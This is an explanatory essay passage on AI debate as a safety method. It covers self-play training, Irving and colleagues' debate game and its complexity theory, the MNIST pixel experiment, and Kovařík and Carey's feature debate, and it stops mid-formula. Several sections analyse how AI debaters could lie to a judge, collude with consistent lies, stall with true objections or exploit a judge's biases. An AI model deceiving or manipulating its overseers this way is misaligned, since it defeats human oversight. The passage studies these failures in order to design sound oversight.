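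Early in training the opponent usually won. It chooses only between "breaks" and "survives" and always moves last, while the proponent has many rungs to choose from and can lose by a single bad choice. Turning any question into a game can give the two sides jobs of very different difficulty, so the side that wins more often during training may simply have the easier job.

Xu and Lieberherr acknowledge that the puzzle isn't hard, that training was slow, and that the method becomes less efficient as the number of possible moves grows. They also had to translate the puzzle into a game by hand. The experiment shows that self-play can find a correct answer from the rules alone, but it gives no reason to prefer self-play to ordinary mathematics for this puzzle.

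### Right answers with imperfect strategies

Xu and Lieberherr argue that a player whose moves stay 100% correct must be perfect, since otherwise its opponent would soon find the weakness. This inference is unsafe because the opponent may have the same weakness, as KataGo's training partner had the same blind spot as KataGo. In a game with a forced win, the loser also stops being a useful test once the other side wins every time, because it has nothing to learn from when nothing it does changes the result.

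A follow-up experiment measured how much this can matter. Xu and Lieberherr (2021), in *Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS*, used quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements about variables that can each be true or false. One of their examples is

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3:\;(x_1\vee x_2\vee\neg x_3)\wedge(x_2\vee x_3)\wedge(x_1\vee x_3),$$

where $\vee$ means "or". The proponent sets $x_1$, the opponent sets $x_2$, and the proponent sets $x_3$. The proponent wins by making $x_1$ and $x_3$ true, since each bracket then contains something true. Long formulas of this kind are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

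The researchers generated ten true and ten false formulas with 21 variables each, and trained the program separately on each one. They judged whether each formula was true by which side came to dominate the games, and were right for all 20. They then tested the dominant side against every possible sequence of moves by the other side. A real winning strategy would have won all of these games, but the program's strategy won on average 87% of them for the true formulas and 85% for the false ones.

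So the program got every answer right, but for some of the formulas it had not learned a strategy that always wins. That may be good enough for someone who only wants the answer. But the researchers knew the answers were right because a conventional solver had checked them. Without that solver, a user would have only the win rate, which can be misleadingly high when the opponent is weak.

### Which questions can become games?

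Xu and colleagues designed a framework called Persephone that automates part of the translation by building the game from a statement in first-order logic. Someone still has to write the statement, which requires the question to have a precise meaning. "Where should I have dinner?" has no precise meaning until somebody defines a good dinner, and a definition that is easy to write down may leave out what the diner cares about.

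The judge must also be able to check the last step. "This program sorts every list correctly" makes a good game, because the opponent names a list and the judge runs the program on it. "This immigration policy would benefit society" doesn't, even if everyone agrees on what counts as a benefit, because the argument ends in predictions that nobody can check when the game is over.

A question can meet both conditions and still be very hard to answer. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the game, the opponent names an even number, the proponent names two numbers, and the judge checks that both are prime and add up to the even number. The judge will never make a mistake, but the opponent has infinitely many opening moves. A proponent that won a billion games would have confirmed at most a billion cases. Turning the question into a game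 makes a single game easy to judge, but answering the question still requires showing that one side can always win.

### Games as practice for reasoning

More recent work uses zero-sum games very differently. Researchers train a language model on games unrelated to the questions they care about, hoping that it becomes better at reasoning in general. Winning one of these games doesn't answer a question, and the model later answers test questions without an opponent or a judge.

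In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and a program applied the rules and gave a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Some roles are easier than others, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with a running average for the same game and role. If the first player in tic-tac-toe had been averaging 0.4, for example, a win would count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

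Self-play raised the average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and from 39.5% to 49.6% for a larger version. Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 39.7% when it instead learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model. Training against a fixed opponent also helped less than self-play, because the model learned to exploit that opponent and then stopped improving.

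Liu and colleagues suggest that habits such as working through cases one by one carried over from the games to mathematics. They used another model to label the written reasoning, and its labels showed this habit in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. These similar rates are suggestive, but the games may also have taught the model something less specific, such as thinking for longer before answering. Qwen3-4B-Base and its larger version had not yet been trained to follow instructions, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had, and it improved only from 23.9% to 25.9%.

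In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more games would help. They had a language model write new ones, but the program judging each game might not apply the intended rules. To reduce this risk, they fixed the code for rewards and hidden information in advance, so the model could write only the rules specific to each game. A second model then programmed the same game from its description without seeing the first version. If the two versions ever gave different results, the researchers discarded the game. This left 26 new games, plus the three from SPIRAL, in 336 variants.

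The model first learned by imitating how a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played these games against itself, and then improved through its own self-play. For comparison, Li and colleagues also had it imitate Qwen3-32B on either the three SPIRAL games alone or ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text each time. The table shows average scores on 13 tests, a different set from the one Liu and colleagues used.

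| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 43.1% |
| Imitation on the SPIRAL games | 60.6% | 42.7% |
| Imitation on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8% | 53.7% |
| Imitation on the GameSmith games | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% | 48.8% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, whatever the material. Imitation added 15.3 points with ordinary problems and 17.0 with the GameSmith games. Self-play then added 2.4 points, compared with between 0.3 and 2.8 on the other three models. For Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, ordinary problems worked better than any of the games, even with self-play.

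Variety seemed to help. With the number of training games held constant, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1% with four kinds of game to 63.5% with 23. Games also have the practical advantage of needing no answer key, because their rules determine who won. The ordinary problems in this comparison came from collections with known answers.

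## Counting primes and reading digits: the original AI debate game

Hintikka's game works only for statements in formal logic. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a game with similar alternating moves for questions in ordinary language, with a person as the judge. They supported it with a small experiment on handwritten digits and a theorem about which questions such a game can settle. The theorem covers a very large class of questions, but it assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

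### The game

The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, such as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. The full debate is only necessary during training. Afterwards, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer.

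Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them runs out of arguments that could change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because a debater who changes their answer loses. This rule keeps the debate on a single line of argument, so the judge never has to weigh every fact about beaches, weather and flights.

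The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium. They also hope the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, since developers might otherwise prefer the less safe method.

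The minimax theorem doesn't establish that the honest side wins, because that depends on the judge and the question. Irving and colleagues accept that the central claim has to be tested separately for each setting.

### Why the payoffs must be opposed

One way to soften step 5 would be to penalise both debaters for an inconclusive result, since a debate that leaves the judge confused wastes everyone's time.

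Suppose Bob notices a serious flaw in Alice's answer that is hard to explain. If he keeps quiet, each has an even chance of winning. If he points it out, he is twice as likely to win as Alice, but there is a 40% chance that the judge is too confused to decide. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| | Bob wins | Alice wins | Inconclusive | Bob's average if inconclusive debates count 0 | Bob's average if they cost both debaters 1 |
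|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps quiet | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Bob points out the flaw | 40% | 20% | 40% | +0.2 | −0.2 |

If an inconclusive debate counts as a draw, the game is zero-sum and Bob should point out the flaw, but if both debaters lose a point, he should keep quiet. The penalty was meant to make debates clearer, but it gives Alice and Bob a shared interest in hiding the flaw from the judge.

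Rewarding both debaters when both are honest has a similar problem. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply directly, so the debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together.

Irving and colleagues have a better way to handle questions that a debate can't settle. A debater may answer that the question is too hard, but must then defend that answer against an opponent who wins by refuting it. For example, suppose the question is who wins a board game with perfect play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice can claim that 100 moves aren't enough to decide it. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins the game within 100 moves, he has refuted Alice's claim and wins the debate. Otherwise, she wins it. The debate stays zero-sum because "we can't tell" can win or lose like any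 other answer.

Players with opposed payoffs can still sometimes cooperate. Two people who disagree about a horse race will both be willing to bet on it, although only one can win. Similarly, two debaters who disagree about how the judge would react to some trick might both want to try it. This is less likely when the debaters are copies of the same system, because they will usually have the same beliefs.

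### P, NP and PSPACE

To find out what a perfectly played debate could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm and used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length $n$ of the question, such as $n^3$. If $n=100$, then $n^3$ is a million steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. An algorithm that needs $2^n$ steps would need about $10^{30}$, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

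The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But if somebody names a group, you can verify it by checking only 44,850 pairs of people. Whether P and NP are the same class is an open question.

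PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible proof in turn and erase each one before starting the next. That might take $10^{30}$ attempts, but the computer only needs enough memory to check one proof at a time.

Now let $H$ be a judge that runs in polynomial time and returns "yes" or "no". Alice wants a "yes" and Bob wants a "no". The more statements they make before the verdict, the harder the questions they can settle:

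| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P |
| One, by Alice | $\exists x:\ H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | $\exists x\,\forall y:\ H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots:\ H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

In a debate with one statement, Alice gives a proof and the judge checks it. When Bob can reply with a second statement, Alice needs a statement he has no good reply to. Two statements are enough to find the best holiday destination if the judge can compare any two, because if Alice names one that isn't the best, Bob names a better one and wins.

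Fortnow (2005) explains in *Beyond NP* that if P and NP were equal, every class with a fixed number of alternating statements would equal P too. A debate of fixed length would then add nothing to what the judge could work out alone. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P either, although complexity theorists widely believe it is.

### How alternating moves reach PSPACE

According to the last row of the table, a computer with limited memory can work out who should win any such debate, and a debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

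The first claim follows from backward induction. A computer can explore the possible debates one at a time. It only has to remember the current debate and which branches it has finished, so it can reuse the rest of its memory.

The second claim is more surprising. Take any program that uses $s$ bits of memory. The memory can be in at most $2^s$ different states, and a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. So if the program ever answers "yes", it does so within $2^s$ steps. Suppose Alice claims that it does. The judge can't run the program for that long, but the debaters can shorten the dispute:

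1. Alice writes down the complete contents of the memory halfway through the run.
2. If her claim is false, either the first half of the run doesn't lead to that midpoint or the second half doesn't lead from it to "yes". Bob picks the half that he thinks is wrong.
3. They repeat this with the half Bob picked, until a single step of the program remains.
4. The judge checks that step.

With 100 bits of memory, the run could last about $10^{30}$ steps, but 100 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. If Alice's original claim is true, she can always give the correct midpoint, and Bob will never find a false half. If it is false, at least one half is false in every round, and Bob can keep choosing a false half until only one false step remains.

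Irving and colleagues conclude that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. Some board games fall within this class. Fortnow cites Even and Tarjan's result that finding the winner in a generalised form of Hex is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Checkers generalised to boards of any size is harder still, because its rules don't limit games to a polynomial number of turns.

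The halving method requires each step to have only one correct result. Suppose Alice claims that she simulated 1,000 flips of a fair coin and every flip came up heads. Bob can challenge any flip, but heads is a plausible result for a single flip. The lie is visible only in the whole sequence, which has a probability of $2^{-1000}$. Irving and colleagues note that one can fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

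### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described a computer that can branch in two ways. At an "existential" branch, it accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a "universal" branch, it accepts only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE if it has polynomial time. Fortnow restates this as a game in which two players take turns writing bits and a polynomial-time judge reads them and names the winner, which is essentially the theoretical model of debate.

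Feige and Kilian studied a different contest in 1997, in which two provers with unlimited computing power compete to convince a polynomial-time judge, and each can send the judge messages that the other doesn't see. This secrecy makes the judge more powerful because it can question the provers separately. With polynomially many turns, these contests can settle every problem in EXP, according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and includes all of PSPACE.

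In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum address a practical case in which a customer with a weak computer pays several servers to run the same program. If the servers report different results, the customer can find out which is right, as long as at least one server is honest. In one of their protocols, the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the computation. They built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

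What Irving and colleagues added was the proposal to train AI systems by playing such a game and to let a person judge it.

### Seven primes or six?

There are six prime numbers up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split the range into halves and say how many primes each half contains. Bob picks a half to challenge, and Alice splits that half the same way.

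| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 for the number 15 and 0 for 16 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. The judge only had to check that Alice's numbers added up in each row and test one number, without counting the primes or looking at the true counts in the third column.

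Alice could instead have said that there are five primes in 1–8 and two in 9–16, but then Bob would have challenged 1–8. Because the two counts must add up to seven, at least one must be wrong. If she had started with the correct answer, six, she could have given the correct count every time, and Bob would have had no error to find.

Doubling the range adds only one round. For all numbers up to $2^{1000}$, the debate takes 1,000 rounds of addition and a test of one number, which a computer can do quickly.

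This example is unusually simple because the judge knows the two halves add up to the total, so a false total always means that at least one half is false. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether this approach works when an argument combines different kinds of evidence in less simple ways.

### How much does the judge have to read?

A thousand rounds is a lot for a person, though not for a computer. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, so that people would have to judge only some of the debates. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge needs to look at.

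They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. Only the bits the judge reads count, so the debate can be enormously long.

The main technique is called cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND and OR. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate.

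In the circuit $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } (x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)$ with inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, both AND gates give 0, so the answer is 0. To claim that the answer is 1, Alice has to give a false output for at least one gate. If she writes 1 for the first AND gate, Bob names that gate, and the judge reads its two inputs, 1 and 0, and Alice's output, 1. Since 1 AND 0 is 0, Bob wins. This works for a circuit of any size, because a false final answer means that at least one gate's output is wrong even though its inputs are right.

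For a circuit with $m$ gates, the judge reads about $\log_2 m$ bits to identify the gate Bob named and three more to check it. With a million gates, the total is about 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the trick to the judge. Any question in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and a circuit of polynomial size can compute that judge's verdict. The debaters first hold the original debate, then Alice works out the verdict gate by gate, and Bob points to an error if there is one. If the circuit has $n^c$ gates, the new judge reads about $c\log_2 n + 3$ bits. They also prove the converse, that debates in which the judge reads so few bits can't settle anything beyond PSPACE (strictly, a version of PSPACE that allows some fixed extra information for each length of question).

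No judge can do much better in general. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads $\ell$ bits can reach fewer than $2^{\ell}$ different places across all possible debates. If the answer may depend on any of the $n$ bits in the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so $\ell$ has to be at least about $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most a few bits.

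Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a question a million bits long, for which they say about 20 queries are enough. But 20 is the minimum, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$, and the number they can guarantee depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has $n^2$ gates, for example, their method needs 43 queries, which is still far fewer than a million.

A person judging real debates would probably have to read more than 43 bits, though, because the method requires a judging procedure that everyone knows in full detail, so that Alice can write out each step and Bob can point to a wrong one. Nobody can write down the circuit for a person's opinion of an essay. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgment, opaque judges such as language models, and debaters with limited computing power as open problems.

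### What the debaters must be able to do

The counting debate is easy for the judge because the debaters do all the difficult computation. To play honestly, Alice has to know how many primes are in the whole range and in each half that comes up, and Bob has to know which of her counts is wrong. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to $2^n$ takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. For $n=1000$, that is about $10^{150}$ steps, so no real debater could compute the total this way.

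Bob's position would be even worse if Alice could count and he couldn't. In the debate about the primes up to 16, if he picked halves at random, he would have to guess right four times in a row to reach the number 15, a 1 in 16 chance. With a single error among $2^{1000}$ numbers, his chance of finding it would be 1 in $2^{1000}$.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they call for more realistic models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) warns that limited computing power might give the dishonest side an advantage. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because the customer only asks for computations that the servers can complete. But AI debate is mainly meant to answer questions for which no one can run every step of the computation, so later protocols have had to account for debaters' limited computing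 power.

### Six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole image, and the judge sees nothing at first. Each debater claims the image shows a certain digit. They then take turns revealing one pixel until the judge has seen six, or four in a second version. They choose which pixels to reveal, but they can't lie about a pixel's position or brightness, and they can't reveal black pixels, which form the background.

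The judge is a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It scores each of the ten digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

The researchers assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie. They didn't train the debaters. Both debaters used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero's look-ahead, but without a neural network to suggest moves. Each debater ran 10,000 simulated continuations per move and could consult the judge throughout. The experiment therefore tests what happens when both sides play very well and know the judge perfectly, but not whether training would lead them to play that way.

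| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate if the liar must name a digit first | Honest debater's win rate if the liar needn't name one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The comparison in the first two columns of percentages is fair to the judge working alone. With random pixels, the judge is right only if the true digit scores higher than all nine others. In the debates, the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image, and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. (They averaged three games for each lie to reduce the effect of chance. Without that step, the honest debater's win rates fell slightly, to 87.7% and 83.8%.)

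Half of the pixels came from a debater trying to mislead the judge, and the judge still did much better than with random pixels. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. Six pixels from a single honest helper would probably have worked even better, but a judge can't tell in advance whether a lone helper is honest.

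The last column shows why it matters that the liar commits to an answer. In that version, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so the liar can hint at a 6 and then switch to an 8 if the honest debater rules out the 6. A liar who has already claimed a 6 can't switch. The ban on switching from Alaska to Hawaii prevents the same tactic.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Liars found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the ban on black pixels probably explains this. An 8 has ink in places where a 5 has none, but the honest debater could not show the judge that those places were empty, which would have been the best evidence against the lie.

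### From pixels to people

We can learn very little about human judges from the experiment. The judge was a small neural network that judged each image only from the pixels the debaters revealed, and the debaters couldn't make a false statement about a pixel. People bring their own beliefs to a debate, and debaters who use words can make false, vague or misleading claims.

Irving and colleagues also informally tried a version with human players. Two people see a photo of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it. They can lie, but each may reveal one pixel, which they can't fake. Suppose the photo shows a cat, and Alice says that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing consistent details until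 he and Alice disagree about a pixel that she can reveal. The honest player usually won, even though the researchers limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar time to think.

The outcome is much less clear when the judge can't reduce the question to a pixel. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma. By calling it the *first* mistake, she accepts everything before it, so she can't switch to an earlier line when Bob defends the lemma. Eventually they may reach an inference so simple that the judge can check it without understanding the terms. Even then, a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides an error, and Irving and colleagues say they don't know whether people could judge such a debate well enough.

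They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If Alice starts with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, especially if his argument relies on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or identifying the questions that people judge badly. They also propose testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers are biased.

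## Revealing facts one at a time: debates before a judge with limited patience

A judge sees only part of the evidence in a debate, and the debaters choose which part. Kovařík and Carey built a mathematical model to find out when the most persuasive answer is also the true one. In the version they analyse most closely, debaters can only state true facts, but a debate can still fail badly if the judge's patience runs out before the important facts have come up.

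### The debate game

The general model, the *debate game*, starts with a "world", a description of everything that matters to the question, which the debaters know but the judge doesn't. In the *answering phase*, the debaters choose their answers simultaneously. In the *argumentation phase*, they take turns arguing until the debate ends. The judge may then run one experiment, such as looking up a claim, before dividing the reward. The answer that earns more is the outcome, and its distance from the truth is the *debate error*. For a question about where to eat, the error could be how disappointed the diner would be.

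Once both answers are fixed, the argumentation phase is a game of perfect information, like Go, so it has a value that backward induction could find. Debaters who know the value for every pair of answers can treat the answering phase as a payoff table, with a row for each of Alice's possible answers and a column for each of Bob's.

A debate is *truth-promoting* if optimal play always leads to an outcome with zero error in every world that could occur, including very unlikely ones. Kovařík and Carey also define looser versions that allow a small error or average the error over all worlds.

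### Feature debate

*Feature debate* is a version of debate simple enough to give definite results. It was inspired by the pixel game that Irving and colleagues played with handwritten digits. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number that depends on those features, such as the probability that some claim is true. Each debater makes $N$ arguments, each revealing one feature, and a coin flip decides who starts.

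The judge knows how likely each world is and correctly revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as facts are revealed, but treats the facts as if they had come up by chance, ignoring that a debater picked them in order to win. Each debater's payoff is how far the opponent's answer is from the judge's final belief, minus how far their own answer is from it. If the judge ends at 0.7 after Alice answered 0.8 and Bob 0.4, Alice gets $0.3-0.1=0.2$ and Bob gets −0.2.

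Suppose two weighted coins lie on a table, and a judge must estimate the probability that exactly one shows heads. The judge can't see the coins but knows that each lands heads 10% of the time. The debaters can see that both show heads, so the true answer is 0. The judge's estimate starts at 18%. It rises to 90% if the debaters reveal one coin, because the other is probably tails, and falls to 0 if they reveal both.

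When each debater gets one argument, the last speaker has a large advantage. If the debater who wants a high number speaks last, they can always leave the judge at 90%, by revealing a coin if the opponent hasn't and otherwise mentioning something irrelevant, such as the colour of the table. If the debater who wants a low number speaks last, the opponent does best to open with something irrelevant. The last speaker then does the same, because revealing a coin would raise the judge's belief, and the judge stays at 18%.

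Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly the numbers between these two final beliefs, here 18% and 90%. If $d(a)$ is the distance from an answer $a$ to the nearest point of this interval, then Alice's payoff, averaged over who starts, is

$$d(a_{\text{Bob}}) - d(a_{\text{Alice}}).$$

(The paper's proof has an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Whatever Bob says, Alice does best by answering from within the interval, which makes this a dominant strategy in the answering phase. In the coin example the truth lies outside the interval, so a debater who honestly answers 0 loses an average of 0.18 per debate to an opponent who gives any answer inside it.

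Giving each debater a second argument would solve the problem. The debater who wants a low number could then reveal both coins, and the opponent couldn't hide them again. The same reasoning covers every question that depends on at most $N$ features. Either debater can reveal all of them alone, so neither can keep the judge from the truth, and the debate is truth-promoting. The limit is $N$ rather than $2N$ because a debater with the wrong answer won't reveal facts that show it is wrong.

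### One fact too many

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its cables are sound. The judge thinks each cable is as likely to be sound as not, and so gives the bridge a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe. In fact, all ten cables are sound. Alice and Bob have two arguments each.

Alice shows that two cables are sound, which raises the judge's belief that the bridge is safe to 1/256, or about 0.4%. Bob describes the paint on the railings, which doesn't change the judge's belief, so it stays there even though the bridge is safe. Debaters who foresee this will both answer 1/256, since the interval of optimal answers has shrunk to that one number.

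Kovařík and Carey call such questions *unfair*. To prove the bridge safe, Alice has to go through every cable, while Bob only has to avoid helping her. If one cable were broken, he could prove the bridge unsafe with a single argument.

Even nine arguments a side would leave the judge's belief at ½. If the judge had thought each cable had only a 1% chance of being sound, nine arguments would leave the belief at 1%. Kovařík and Carey consider the limiting case, in which the features' true values had a prior probability of zero. The error is then 1, the largest possible, even when the debaters are only one argument short.

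A parity question can be just as hard for both sides. If the question is whether the number of heads among ten fair coins is odd, the judge's estimate stays at ½ until the last coin is revealed. With nine arguments a side, the debater with the wrong answer can keep the last coin from being revealed, so the only optimal answer is ½, which is wrong by ½ however the coins landed. One could defend this result, since the judge is no worse off than before the debate and ½ fairly describes what the judge knows.

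That defence doesn't work if the coins are weighted. Suppose each of the ten lands heads 1% of the time, but all ten show heads. As the debaters reveal coins, the probability the judge assigns to an odd number of heads goes from 9% to 92%, then 7%, then 93%. The judge is confident after every argument and changes sides each time. Kovařík and Carey call such debates *unstable*. A judge with accurate beliefs about the coins would almost never see this, because the probability of ten heads is $10^{-20}$. A judge who wrongly believed that fair coins rarely land heads could see it often.

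Debaters can also *stall*. Bob points out an apparent problem with Alice's answer, such as a missing bolt, and the judge's confidence in it drops sharply. There is a good explanation, but Alice has to use an argument to give it, and some problems take several. If Alice has five arguments and needs three to prove her case and two to answer each objection, she can answer one objection but not two. Bob's objections are all true, and he wins because the judge stops listening before Alice has answered them all.

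One possible remedy is a second debate about whether Bob is arguing fairly. Kovařík and Carey warn that this question might be even harder to judge than the original one.

### Weighing pros and cons

Debate is easier to analyse when each fact counts for or against an answer independently of the others, as in a list of pros and cons. The natural scale for such evidence is log-odds. A probability $p$ has log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 50% corresponds to 0, and higher probabilities to positive numbers. On this scale Bayes' rule becomes addition:

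$$\text{final log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + \text{sum of the evidence strengths},$$

where the strength of a fact is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{claim false})}.$$

With natural logarithms, a fact of strength 1 is about 2.7 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Facts with negative strength count against the claim.

The best strategy is to use your strongest arguments and, once they run out, mention irrelevant facts. Suppose Alice says a used car is reliable and Bob says it isn't. Alice has six arguments of strength 1, Bob has two of strength 2, and the judge starts at 50%.

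| Arguments a side | Alice's total | Bob's total | Judge's final belief that the car is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 88% |

The correct answer here is 88%, because the complete evidence supports it. After two arguments from each side, the judge is further from 88% than with no debate. The judge ends up closer than at the start only if each side makes at least five arguments.

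Because the order of addition doesn't matter, each length of debate has only one optimal answer. With two arguments per side, both debaters would answer 12%.

A judge who knows that debaters lead with their strongest arguments can at least tell how unsettled the question is. After two arguments a side, the judge knows that Alice's remaining arguments are each no stronger than 1. If eight facts bear on the question, the four still missing could add at most 4 in her favour, moving the log-odds from −2 to 2, so the probability could still be as high as 88%. The judge can use the same kind of bound to stop early once the losing side can no longer catch up.

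Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about juries. Their jury also mistakes selected evidence for a random sample, and it starts out biased. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. But their litigants pay for the evidence they produce, whereas feature debate gives both sides the same fixed number of arguments. In the car example, that limit hurts the side whose case rests on many small points.

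Adding debaters can also change the result. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models a judge who adds up log-odds and ignores selection, but allows any number of debaters. They take turns choosing one of two answers, and those who chose the winning answer have an equal chance of the reward. Suppose the truth is slightly easier to support, but the debaters would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Two debaters will both tell the truth, because a lone truth-teller beats a lone liar. With three debaters, the answer with more supporters wins whether or not it is true, so each wants to join the majority, and their slight preference for error leads them all to lie. In general, under these assumptions, debaters tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer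 the judge to be right, the pattern reverses, and two debaters both lie.

### When later details matter less

Kovařík and Carey prove a better guarantee for questions where a few features matter most and the rest only refine the answer. They assume that each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature's value instead of the whole value. The first digit shows whether the value is in the upper or lower half of its range, the second narrows it to a quarter, and so on.

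Let $f(w)$ be the correct answer in world $w$, whose features are $w_1, w_2, \dots$ The assumption is that for any two worlds $w$ and $w'$,

$$|f(w)-f(w')| \;\le\; L\sum_i 2^{-i}\,|w_i-w'_i| .$$

So the first feature can change the answer by at most $L/2$, the second by at most $L/4$, and the whole world by at most $L$. A debater who wants to bring the judge close to the truth can reveal a digit of feature 1, then one each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After $n(n+1)/2$ arguments a side, the error is at most

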